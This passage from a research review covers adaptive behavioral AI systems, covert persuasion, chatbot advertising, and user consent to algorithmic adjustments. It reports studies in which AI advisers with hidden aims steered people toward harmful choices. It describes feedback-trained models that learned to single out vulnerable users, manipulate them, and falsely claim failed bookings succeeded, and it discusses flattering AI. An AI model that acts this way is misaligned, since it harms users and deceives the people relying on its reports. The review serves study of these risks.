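| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the adviser helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the adviser helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
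| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, but only the figures used here match the pooled rate in its results.) PNAS published the final version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the estimate in that version is that the advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight.

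The list of tactics added little to the effect. For purchases, it may have made the adviser easier to catch, but the percentages imply groups of about 38, with 5 people noticing something in one group and 11 in the other. The researchers also didn't ask about hidden motives, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money. The products had no brand names, so that participants would not start with a favorite. Even with the neutral adviser, participants switched to a harmful purchase more than a quarter of the time. Sabour and colleagues suggest that leftover biases in the model may be responsible, but people may also lack firm opinions about an unbranded fitness tracker. The team excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, which was a sensible protection but removed many of the people health apps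 are meant to serve.

### Advertising inside the answer

A hidden aim can also be commercial. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. To choose an ad, a language model sorted the conversation into one of 576 narrow topics and inferred the user's demographics, interests and personality from what they had typed. The software then picked one of ten products that suited the topic, and the chatbot worked it into its answer. For example, the chatbot might recommend a particular travel company, along with sights to see, to someone planning a trip.

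Participants found answers with unlabeled ads more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. Even when the ads were labeled, 49% noticed no advertising. Some noticed the product mentions but did not think of them as advertising. Once they learned what the chatbot was doing, participants found it manipulative and intrusive.

The experiment focused on how people perceived the chatbot, so its effect on purchases is uncertain. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, report that many participants thought the chatbot had affected their decisions, but people are poor judges of an influence they didn't notice. A Princeton study of shopping conversations, described by Yamashita (2026) in ITmedia NEWS, provides more direct evidence. Chatbots that promoted advertised products, partly by quietly disparaging the alternatives, roughly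 tripled how often people chose the advertised products.

ChatGPT now shows ads on its free and low-cost tiers, as Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) describe in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. An ad placed beside an answer is easier to recognize than one written into it.

Tang's system adapted to its users without closing the loop, because it wasn't designed to measure whether an ad had worked. A company that tracked clicks or purchases could easily add such a measure.

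### Why the results differ

The amount of exposure probably explains much of the difference. Sabour's advisers had at least ten turns to discuss a single decision, while the political chatbot could influence people only when its topic came up. A study of biased autocomplete in *Science Advances* supports this explanation. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the experiments included more than 2,500 people and covered issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Those who wrote with biased suggestions moved toward the suggested view without realizing it. The influence was covert, as in the political experiment, but these people were already writing about the issue.

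Keeping persuasion covert also limits what a chatbot can say. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive mainly because it produced large amounts of information quickly, and coached experts could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot can't add a page of economic statistics to an answer on an unrelated topic without making the attempt to persuade obvious.

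A reminder system such as Oralytics can bring up its topic unprompted, but its messages are short and users don't discuss them with the system. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than static messages from the same models.

Whether the person wants advice also matters. Someone who asks which tracker to buy intends to act on the answer. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged, so an attitude survey could miss the effect.

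People may also resist an AI less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

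Suspicion restores some of that resistance. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, which made it 28% less persuasive. A persuader therefore gains something by hiding a motive, but the gain is modest compared with the tenfold advantage of the open condition over the covert one in the political experiment.

Unsettled views should be easier to move. Sabour's participants had only just seen the options. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) chose conspiracy theories that each participant was unsure about and found that AI could substantially raise or lower belief in them. The political chatbot argued against a view the person already held, but such views can't have been very firm, because one open conversation moved views on the same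 policy by 21 points.

Finally, Sabour's team measured preferences right after the conversation, when an effect is likely to be largest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation in the political experiment faded at that rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is still four times the covert effect. So timing alone cannot explain the difference.

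A health or sleep assistant has several features associated with large effects. People ask for its advice, it returns to the same subject every day, and few users have firm views on whether an afternoon walk helps more than an earlier dinner. Its objective therefore matters a great deal. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a side persuaded people, while their natural political lean had no detectable effect. In Sabour's experiment someone wrote the harmful objective, but a system can also learn one.

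### How a reminder system learns to alarm people

Suppose a sleep app sends each user one message a night. It can be calm ("Time to wind down") or alarming ("Your sleep is damaging your heart. Tap to see how badly"). The reward is 1 if the user taps the message and 0 otherwise. Most users are steady, but one in ten worries a lot about their health. In this invented example, they tap at these rates:

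| | Calm message | Alarming message |
|---|---|---|
| Steady users (90%) | 20% | 15% |
| Worried users (10%) | 20% | 80% |
| All users | 20% | 21.5% |

At first the app picks messages at random. With 1,000 users, it sends about 15,000 calm messages and 15,000 alarming ones in a month, and users tap about 3,000 of the calm ones and 3,225 of the alarming ones. An algorithm with a single rule for everyone would move toward alarming messages, even though nine in ten users tap them less often than calm ones.

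The algorithm could get even more taps by sending different messages to different users. Suppose all the worried users open the app at 2 a.m. and nobody else does. The algorithm can learn to send alarming messages to the 2 a.m. users and calm ones to everyone else, even if it has no data on who is worried. This raises the tap rate to 26%.

Now suppose calm messages add 5 minutes of sleep, while alarming ones reduce worried users' sleep by 20. With the targeted rule, the average user sleeps 2.5 minutes longer than she would with no messages. The company could truthfully advertise this, even though one user in ten sleeps 20 minutes less. A check for too many or too few messages, like the one in Oralytics, would not catch the problem, because everyone still gets one message a night.

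So far the algorithm has only found the worried users, but it could also create more of them. Suppose ten nights of alarming messages turn one steady user in ten into a worried one, and the app loses half a tap per steady user over those nights. Afterwards, each newly worried user taps 80% of messages instead of 20%, which averages 0.06 extra taps per night across everyone who received the alarming messages. The app recovers its loss in about nine nights. An algorithm that maximizes taps over a year would therefore gain from sending the alarming messages, while one that counts only the next tap would not.

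Approving messages in advance would prevent all of this, provided the reviewers reject alarming ones. Oralytics and the Fitbit trial had that safeguard, but the home sleep agent could produce an alarming message that no person had reviewed.

### Preferences that a system can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preferences that change over time, partly because of what an AI system does. Standard training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same while the system learns to satisfy them.

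Let θ₁ be a person's preferences today and θ₂ her preferences tomorrow, and let a₁ and a₂ be the system's actions on those days. A natural objective is to maximize her total satisfaction, judged each day by the preferences she has that day:

total = r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₂) + …

But the system's actions also affect her later preferences. It can therefore raise the total by giving her what she wants or by making her want something easier to provide, and both count as success under the formula.

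If a system were judged by its user's initial preferences, a smoker who initially wants cigarettes would get no help in wanting them less. Judging it by the user's final preferences would reward it for making the user easy to please. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such definitions of success and found that each one either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. The problem is especially serious for behavioral interventions because people often use them to change what they want or do.

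Carroll and colleagues found that a shorter time horizon can partly help. Oralytics and the Fitbit algorithm, for example, had short horizons and so had no incentive to change a user's preferences now for a later gain. But a short horizon would not protect the worried users in the example, because alarming messages get more taps from them the same night.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that used reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Some encouraged users' harmful habits, and some told users that a failed booking had gone through.

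Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A tester who sampled conversations at random would mostly have seen good behavior. Extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

### What later work has added

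Since then, OpenAI's GPT-4o update has shown that training partly on real users' ratings can contribute to a similar problem in a product. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the concern to dishonesty that models can pick up from interacting with biased users.

Experiments with people have also tested whether approval is a good guide to honest advice. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which participants rated flattering and non-flattering AI as objective equally often. The flattering models' responses seldom stated outright that the user was right. When one user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model's response was that his actions seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

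In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated the AI that promoted a theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and reported greater trust in AI afterwards. A system trained on those ratings would learn to mislead. In Sabour's purchase results, by contrast, participants were more likely to find the neutral adviser helpful, so training on their ratings would have discouraged the hidden aim. For emotional problems, the neutral adviser led the one with a simple hidden aim by less than a percentage point, so a system would learn almost nothing from the difference.

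Engagement may be a worse guide than approval. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) describes long-term studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system rewarded for time spent would be rewarded for this pattern. Gausen also warns that training on short-term preferences may favor features that produce it.

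*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) mathematically models an AI that values both accuracy and how well off the user feels. In this model, the AI tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who don't understand it mistake the AI's agreement for information.

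### A long-running loop that learns from each user

None of these experiments tested a system that learned from each real user for months while pursuing an aim the user did not share. The political chatbot ran for eight weeks, but with a fixed aim. Sabour's advisers could respond to a person within a conversation but did not learn from one participant how to influence the next. Williams's models learned from feedback, but the users were simulated. The Fitbit algorithm learned from real people for 60 days, but it used pooled data and worked toward a goal that most of them presumably shared.

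Such a loop might have larger effects than any of these experiments found, because it could discard whatever failed with a particular person and repeat whatever worked. It might also have smaller effects, because people tire of prompts and an app like Oralytics collects too little data to model any one person in detail. A chatbot that reads what its users write every day has much more data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is a fair challenge to predictions about elections, where outsiders can look for effects, but weaker evidence about private apps, where the company holds the records and users may not know that anything has changed.

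Researchers could test such a loop without steering anyone toward harm. For example, an app could learn to steer participants toward one of two equally healthy breakfasts, after they had agreed not to be told its aim. A comparison group would get the same number of messages, chosen by a fixed rule, and researchers would measure both groups' choices every week. The study would need enough participants to detect a large effect on a small group, since Williams's models learned to target only one user in fifty.

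## Does disclosure weaken the intervention, and can users bear being asked?

The breakfast study would hide the app's aim because participants who knew it might respond differently. Companies can likewise justify not disclosing ordinary adjustments by arguing that an intervention may stop working once people understand it. They can also argue that asking permission for each adjustment would wear people out. Researchers have tested both claims, but mostly with one-off choices, phone overuse and coding agents, and seldom with health reminders.

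The effect of disclosure may depend on what the company discloses. Suppose again that a company sells the sleep agent, which has just added a reminder for one customer to take an afternoon walk. The company could tell her when she signs up that her reminders will change as the agent learns. It could tell her that the agent added this reminder because she tends to sleep less after days with fewer steps. Or it could explain the tactic, for example that the reminder comes at three o'clock because she is usually free then and more likely to act on it.

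### Nudges that come with an explanation

Most of the evidence concerns nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without taking any option away. The most common nudge in these experiments is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. A disclosed default might be a pre-ticked donation box with a note that the researchers ticked it to encourage giving.

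*Nudgeability* describes two reasons to expect a note disclosing a nudge to weaken its effect. Nudges supposedly act on automatic processes, so they may work only when people are unaware of them. People who notice they are being steered may also resist, which psychologists call reactance. But a note could strengthen a default if people read it as a recommendation.

On average, disclosure seems to make little difference. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. In the 55 comparisons that measured people's choices, disclosed nudges worked slightly better than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If outcomes follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

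Even that small benefit is doubtful. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and two corrections for this lowered the estimate to −0.09 and −0.04, neither of which differs clearly from zero. A third correction raised it to 0.40. The 14 preregistered comparisons, in which researchers committed to their hypotheses beforehand, averaged 0.04. The evidence suggests that disclosure doesn't cause a large loss of effectiveness, but a moderate loss remains possible because one of the corrected intervals extends to −0.27.

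Generalizing from these experiments to a reminder app is also risky. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 comparisons, and most of the choices were hypothetical or had low stakes. Bruns and colleagues found only one effect (−0.05) in the category that best fits reminders, decision assistance, which means help with self-regulation. Only two effects came from the field, both in *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*. In that study, fresh fruit sold about as well with a disclosure message as without one. But the message told customers only that the aim was to help them choose healthy food, not that the researchers had rearranged the products.

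Nudges may also have little effect for disclosure to weaken. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that they may be much less effective than their supporters thought. If a covert nudge barely changes behavior, finding that a disclosed one does equally well is weak evidence that disclosure would preserve the effect of a stronger intervention.

An analysis of 87 tests described by the University of Pennsylvania looked at the elements of disclosure separately. Disclosure helped in 38% of the tests and had no effect in 60%. Explaining how the nudge works was the only element that seemed to make nudges significantly more effective. That is the opposite of what the "in the dark" theory predicts, although some of the tests that found no effect may have been too small to detect one.

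### Apps that explain their prompts

A phone app that interrupts people dozens of times is closer to a closed-loop intervention than a ticked box is. *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in an app of the same name for people who overuse their phones. The 71 participants, aged 18 to 27, chose the apps they wanted help with. When Time2Stop classified their use of one as overuse, it covered the screen, and they had to type 12 random digits to continue or leave the app they were using.

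For four weeks, each phone switched daily among four versions. One interrupted people at random, and another used a fixed model of each person's habits. The other two used the same model, retrained every night on users' feedback. Only one of those two included an explanation, which showed icons for the three kinds of data that had contributed most to the judgment, such as location or app use. Users could tap for more detail.

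| Version | App visits, compared with baseline week | Time in apps, compared with baseline week |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Fixed model | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Adaptive, no explanation | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| Adaptive, with explanation | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Users agreed that an interruption was justified 53.8% more often, in relative terms, when the model's interruptions came with explanations than when they didn't. With explanations, they also left the app 11.4% more often when interrupted, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Yet they spent slightly more time in the apps overall. The difference was about four minutes a day, based on the baseline week's average of 214 minutes a day, and could easily be chance.

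The two adaptive versions used the same model, so the explanations must have changed how people responded to the app, not the quality of the app's decisions. Orzikulova and colleagues think the explanations helped people recognize their own overuse, and some participants described this. But people might also have agreed because the reason looked official. The app retrained on their answers, so if explanations make users more likely to agree, the model will learn to interrupt them more.

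Participants were divided over the explanations, with 45% ranking the explained version first and 43% the unexplained version. However, 19% ranked the explained version third, compared with 8% for the unexplained version. Some found reasons like "location" too broad, and one already knew about the overuse and saw no need for an explanation. A system could easily let such users turn the explanations off.

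Time2Stop tested only the disclosure of what the system did on each occasion. All participants learned at the start that some versions would adapt, but not which version would run on which day, so the trial can't show whether knowing that some versions would adapt weakened the effect.

A tactic can also work when it is completely visible. The app One Sec openly makes people wait briefly before another app opens and lets them cancel. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that One Sec reduced actual app openings by 57% over six weeks in a field experiment with 280 people, but that experiment did not compare the visible delay with a hidden one. The paper continues this work on phone overuse by using wearable sensors to predict sessions that people will regret. It addresses when to interrupt people, not whether explaining the interruption helps.

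People who use an app such as One Sec presumably want to cut down. Disclosure weakens persuasion more when people don't share the persuader's aim, as the earlier experiment with warnings about ChatGPT's political bias found. A designer who expects that explaining an intervention would ruin it should therefore consider whether users would object to its aim.

The case for withholding exact timing is stronger. Some Time2Stop participants came to expect the fixed model's interruptions, and one found the random ones refreshing because they were hard to predict. The Parkinson's trial similarly hid the sequence of dose times while showing patients the limits. A company can withhold the timing of future prompts and still explain each prompt it delivers.

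### How many questions would that be?

The number of questions depends on whether the system asks the user about each decision or each change to its decision rule. The table below gives both counts for three systems described earlier: a sitting monitor that decides every minute of a 16-hour day, the toothbrushing app Oralytics and the home sleep agent.

| System | Questions if it asks about each decision | Questions if it asks about each rule change |
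|---|---|---|
| Sitting monitor with a fixed rule | 960 a day | None |
| Oralytics | 2 a day, or 140 over 70 days | 1 a week, or 10 over 70 days |
| Sleep agent | Up to 3 a day, its limit on reminders | 1 in the trial week |

An experiment on AI agents gives a rough idea of how long it takes to answer such questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Those who had to allow or refuse all 18 of its actions took 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per action. At that pace, answering a question about every action would take more than two hours a day for a user of the sitting monitor, and 16 seconds a day, or nearly two minutes a week, for a user of Oralytics. Even if a participant needed a full minute to consider a change to the rule, one weekly question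 would take less time than 14 about individual prompts.

Another drawback of asking about each prompt is that the question itself acts as a prompt. Someone whose phone asks at 9 p.m. whether it may remind her to brush her teeth has just been reminded. The system can no longer leave her unprompted, and researchers can no longer compare evenings with and without a prompt. Asking about the rule for next week's prompts interferes much less.

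These counts could be higher or lower. A less cautious sleep agent could rewrite three reminders every night, which would mean 21 questions a week. Many of Oralytics's Sunday revisions may have been too small to be worth asking about.

### What people do with repeated requests

A request protects people only if they consider it, and cookie banners suggest that many don't. According to Euronews (2026), roughly 54% of Europeans accept cookies and 26% refuse them without much thought. The design of the banner also affects the answer. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a field experiment that randomized banners, found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design was neutral, and that putting options behind extra clicks pushed people toward the options that were easier to reach. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), designs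 that favored refusal lowered agreement to 53%, from roughly nine in ten in an earlier experiment. If the layout can change so many answers, a click is weak evidence of what someone wants.

People who use AI agents for programming face more consequential requests, such as whether the agent may delete a file, and often approve them just as quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the agent in the home sleep system, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasize their weakness.

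However, users' own accounts also suggest that many don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, only 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well understate that. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites usage data showing that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. Fatigue need not explain the whole increase, since experienced users may have more reason to trust the agent.

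The content of the prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A behavioral system could easily make the same mistake with an accurate message such as "Evening prompt probability will change from 0.31 to 0.44." Users can judge the change if the message instead reads "You will get about one more evening reminder a week."

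People seem to pay more attention to rarer and larger questions. Claude Code sometimes asks the user to approve a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections probably just mean that the user wants a better plan. Still, 76.6% of the practitioners in Salerno's survey reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. These findings support asking users about changes to the rule, which resemble a plan, rather than about each prompt.

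### Asking only at a limit

A system can ask fewer questions if it acts freely within limits and asks only before crossing one. Yan's experiment is the closest test of this. It tested three designs on 113 people from outside the software industry. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action, while another decided only on those that a model had flagged. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

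| Design | Questions per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| User decides flagged actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act, and then they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate leaves out actions that some of the stricter users had already blocked with "never". Counting those as refusals lowers the approval rate to 58%, which is still higher than the 40% among people who decided every action. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

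The second group answered 44% fewer questions than the first but spent only 16% less time, perhaps because the model had removed the easy questions. Counting notifications can therefore overstate how much a design reduces the burden on users.

For behavioral systems, the result suggests that a limit should settle future decisions in advance. "No more than three reminders a day, and none after 10 p.m." settles many of them, but with "ask me before adding a reminder" the user still has to decide each time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a related design with 16 people. Its system, ConLeash, reuses an earlier approval only within set boundaries, so approving one action doesn't approve every similar one.

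### Summaries, undo buttons and better moments

A periodic summary would collect a week's adjustments in one message. It would suit Oralytics, whose algorithm changed its rule on Sundays, but nobody seems to have tested one in a behavioral intervention. The nearest evidence comes from cookie consent, where Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single choice in the browser would leave people better off than a choice on every site, mainly by saving time. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* adds that people can make the browser choice at a convenient moment. The European Commission has proposed such a setting, but Kollnig (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem* that member states proposed rejecting it on June 18, 2026.

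Users can give one answer to all cookie banners because the question is much the same each time, but a sleep agent's changes differ from week to week. A user may discover a bad change only after living with it for six days. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than all at the end.

A notice with an undo button avoids that delay because the change takes effect at once and the user can reverse it. Research on phone permissions arrived at a similar idea. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) aimed to spare users requests that they would expect, could reverse or wouldn't worry about, so that they would pay attention to the rest. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) cites earlier work showing that a record the user can check afterwards could replace requests for reversible or low-risk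 permissions. Neither paper tested an undo button on behavioral prompts.

An undo button also makes every adjustment a default, because the change stays in place if the user ignores the notice. The cookie experiments suggest that the button's position will matter a great deal. If it is two menus deep, few people will press it, and the company shouldn't treat their inaction as approval.

The system could also wait to ask until the user is receptive. Wang, Sporrel and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application*, tested this for reminders, though not for consent requests. Their app had 84 decision points a week but could send at most 14 reminders, and it learned when to send them from the person's calendar, the time of day and past exercise. In a one-week test, the seven participants reacted to 83.3% of the reminders within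 50 minutes. The study did not compare these with reminders sent at fixed times.

Questions about consent may need different timing from reminders. Wang's algorithm was rewarded when people exercised, so it searched for moments when they would comply. An algorithm rewarded whenever users approved a change could learn to ask when they were too busy or tired to object. A company could avoid this by letting each user pick a regular time for these questions, such as Sunday morning, and keeping the old rule in place until she answers.

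## Which adjustments need consent?

A company that asks its users for consent still has to decide which adjustments to ask about. Philosophers and research ethicists have proposed several tests for this, and they disagree partly because they have different ideas of what consent is for.

To compare the tests, suppose a customer subscribes to the sleep agent. The company tells her at sign-up that the agent will send up to three reminders a day to help her sleep. It will use data on her sleep, steps, phone use and television use, and it will adjust the timing and wording of the reminders as it learns. She agrees. Over the next month, the agent makes six changes without telling her:

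- It moves her 10 p.m. reminder to 10:10.
- It replaces "Time to wind down" with "You've let yourself down again tonight."
- It starts reading her message metadata, meaning whom she texts and when, but not what they write.
- It slowly dims her bedroom lamp from ten o'clock.
- It starts to favor whichever reminders get her to open the app.
- It recommends a paid sleep course from a partner company, which pays a commission.

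### Agreeing to the limits once

On the simplest view, the customer has already consented to any change that stays within the goal and limits she accepted. The Parkinson's patients described earlier gave similar consent when they accepted a time window for each dose.

People also make agreements that bind their later selves. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas. Problem gamblers can ask casinos to turn them away. In some places, a person with bipolar disorder can sign a statement while she is well, asking doctors to treat her during a later episode even if she refuses. The case for just-in-time interventions is similar, since people decide while calm what should happen when they are tempted or ill.

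These arrangements support the sleep company's case less than they seem to. Odysseus set his own terms and knew what his crew would do, whereas the customer accepted terms the company wrote and can't know what the agent will do in week three. A recovering drinker who lists the bars that should trigger an alert is much closer to Odysseus. Self-binding also works by overriding a later refusal, but the customer can cancel whenever she likes. So the comparison may justify the company in acting without asking her again, but it gives no reason to ignore her if she objects.

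Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, doubts that people can give meaningful consent this far ahead, because they agree to uses of their data "for purposes they could not reasonably have contemplated". Most people also don't read the terms. One study Yeung cites estimated that a person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they accept. Complete notices overwhelm people, but shortening them enough to be read leaves out information people need.

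A defender of consent to limits can answer that this dilemma applies to descriptions of what a company will do, and that a statement of what it won't do can be much shorter. "Never more than three reminders a day" fits on a phone screen and stays true however much the agent learns. This answer works as long as the limits are concrete. In the customer's case, the terms cap the number of reminders and list the data, but they don't restrict the wording, so they allow the guilt-inducing message.

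This view also assumes that the customer's goal doesn't change. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo et al., 2026) describes a system that watches a person's screen, infers what she is currently trying to do, and builds a software tool to help with it. It shows her the inferred goal and lets her edit it. In a test with 14 people, three-quarters of the ratings of inferred goals were at least "accurate" or "useful". That is good enough for a writing tool, which she can ignore if it doesn't help. But a behavioral system with the wrong goal would push her toward something she doesn't want, so it should ask her to confirm an inferred goal before acting on it.

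### Authorizing something specific

A dispute over medical trials shows why a general agreement may not be enough even when researchers follow it fully. In a trial within a cohort, researchers enroll patients with some condition in a large group and follow their health records over time. To test a treatment, they pick eligible patients at random and offer it to them. The rest continue their usual care and serve as the comparison group.

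In the original version of the design, patients joining the cohort agreed only to the collection of their data. Researchers later asked those they picked for the treatment for consent, but did not tell the comparison group about the trial. Kim and colleagues think this can sometimes be ethical, and compared the patients who weren't told to people whom a random telephone survey does not call. But they expected regulators to object, so they proposed asking everyone at the start for broad consent to random selection in future trials. Vickers and colleagues defended the same approach as "just-in-time consent". They argued that it spares patients information about treatments they may never receive, and the disappointment of missing out on one that sounds appealing.

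Weijer, Goldstein and Taljaard (2017), in *TwiC or treat?*, reject the original version and think that even the broad version falls short of full consent. They rely on Faden and Beauchamp's distinction, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, between effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules, and autonomous authorization, which satisfies the ethical requirement to respect a person. A signature can give effective consent without being an autonomous authorization.

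Their argument starts from the fact that research exposes people to risk for the benefit of others. Following Kant, they hold that researchers must not treat participants merely as a means. Participants avoid being treated this way by learning what the study is for and adopting its goal as their own, which they can't do if they don't know the goal. Someone who agrees in advance to unspecified trials may therefore have consented to every procedure without authorizing any particular trial.

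The parallel with a sleep agent is imperfect. Patients in the comparison group received the care they would have had anyway, while the customer is subject to every change the agent makes, so she has a stronger claim to know about the changes. On the other hand, she knows what the agent is for. Because Weijer and colleagues focus on aims, a learning system can pass their test more easily than it first appears. A customer who wants to sleep better still shares the agent's aim when it moves her reminder ten minutes later. She would have authorized much less if the company had described the aim as "improving your wellbeing", which could cover almost anything.

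The test does reveal that a learning system experiments on each user partly to benefit others, an aim companies may forget to mention. Oralytics, for example, kept some randomness in its prompts so that researchers could analyze the data afterwards. A user who knows only that an app will help her brush her teeth hasn't agreed to that second purpose. One sentence at sign-up would be enough to tell her about it.

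Critics can object that this standard is too demanding. If people must know what they are authorizing, a system that hasn't yet learned what it will do could never get full consent, and longer explanations might leave users understanding less. Weijer and colleagues accept that shorter explanations may reduce anxiety or improve comprehension, but argue that they could also reduce autonomy. When full consent is impracticable, they want researchers to admit the shortfall and ask an ethics committee to approve it. The committee would have to find that the research has important social value, would not be feasible otherwise, and poses minimal risk. This is a good answer for a university, but a company selling a sleep agent usually has no such committee.

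### Influence that the user cannot see

Other philosophers care more about how a system influences people than about what those people signed. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk reports in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) that they mean influence a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover by trying to work out what was affecting her decision.

Sax (2021) argues in *Optimization of What?* that it matters whether a person knows someone is trying to influence her. If she knows, she can weigh that fact along with everything else. If she doesn't, someone else's plan has shaped her decision, which is then no longer fully her own. For example, when the lamp makes the customer drowsy at half past ten, she puts it down to a long day and goes to bed.

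*Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) applies this idea to software that adapts to its user. Advocates of nudging suggest that cafeterias put healthy food at eye level, where people are more likely to choose it. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in. Websites and apps already do this, and people seldom notice, because when they use a familiar tool they pay attention to the task instead of the tool.

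Susser therefore wants companies to disclose that they use such a system, what outcome they intend, and how the system achieves it. He also wants designers to sometimes make the workings visible, even if that makes the product less smooth to use. Under this standard, the company would have to say that the lamp dims to make her sleepy, and a line in the settings about "smart lighting" would not be enough.

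Yeung calls nudges that update continuously from data, such as Google Maps directions, "hypernudges". A speed hump, by contrast, is fixed and slows every vehicle, including ambulances. A driver using Google Maps is free to ignore its advice, but it then immediately recalculates her route using her position and live data about everyone else's traffic.

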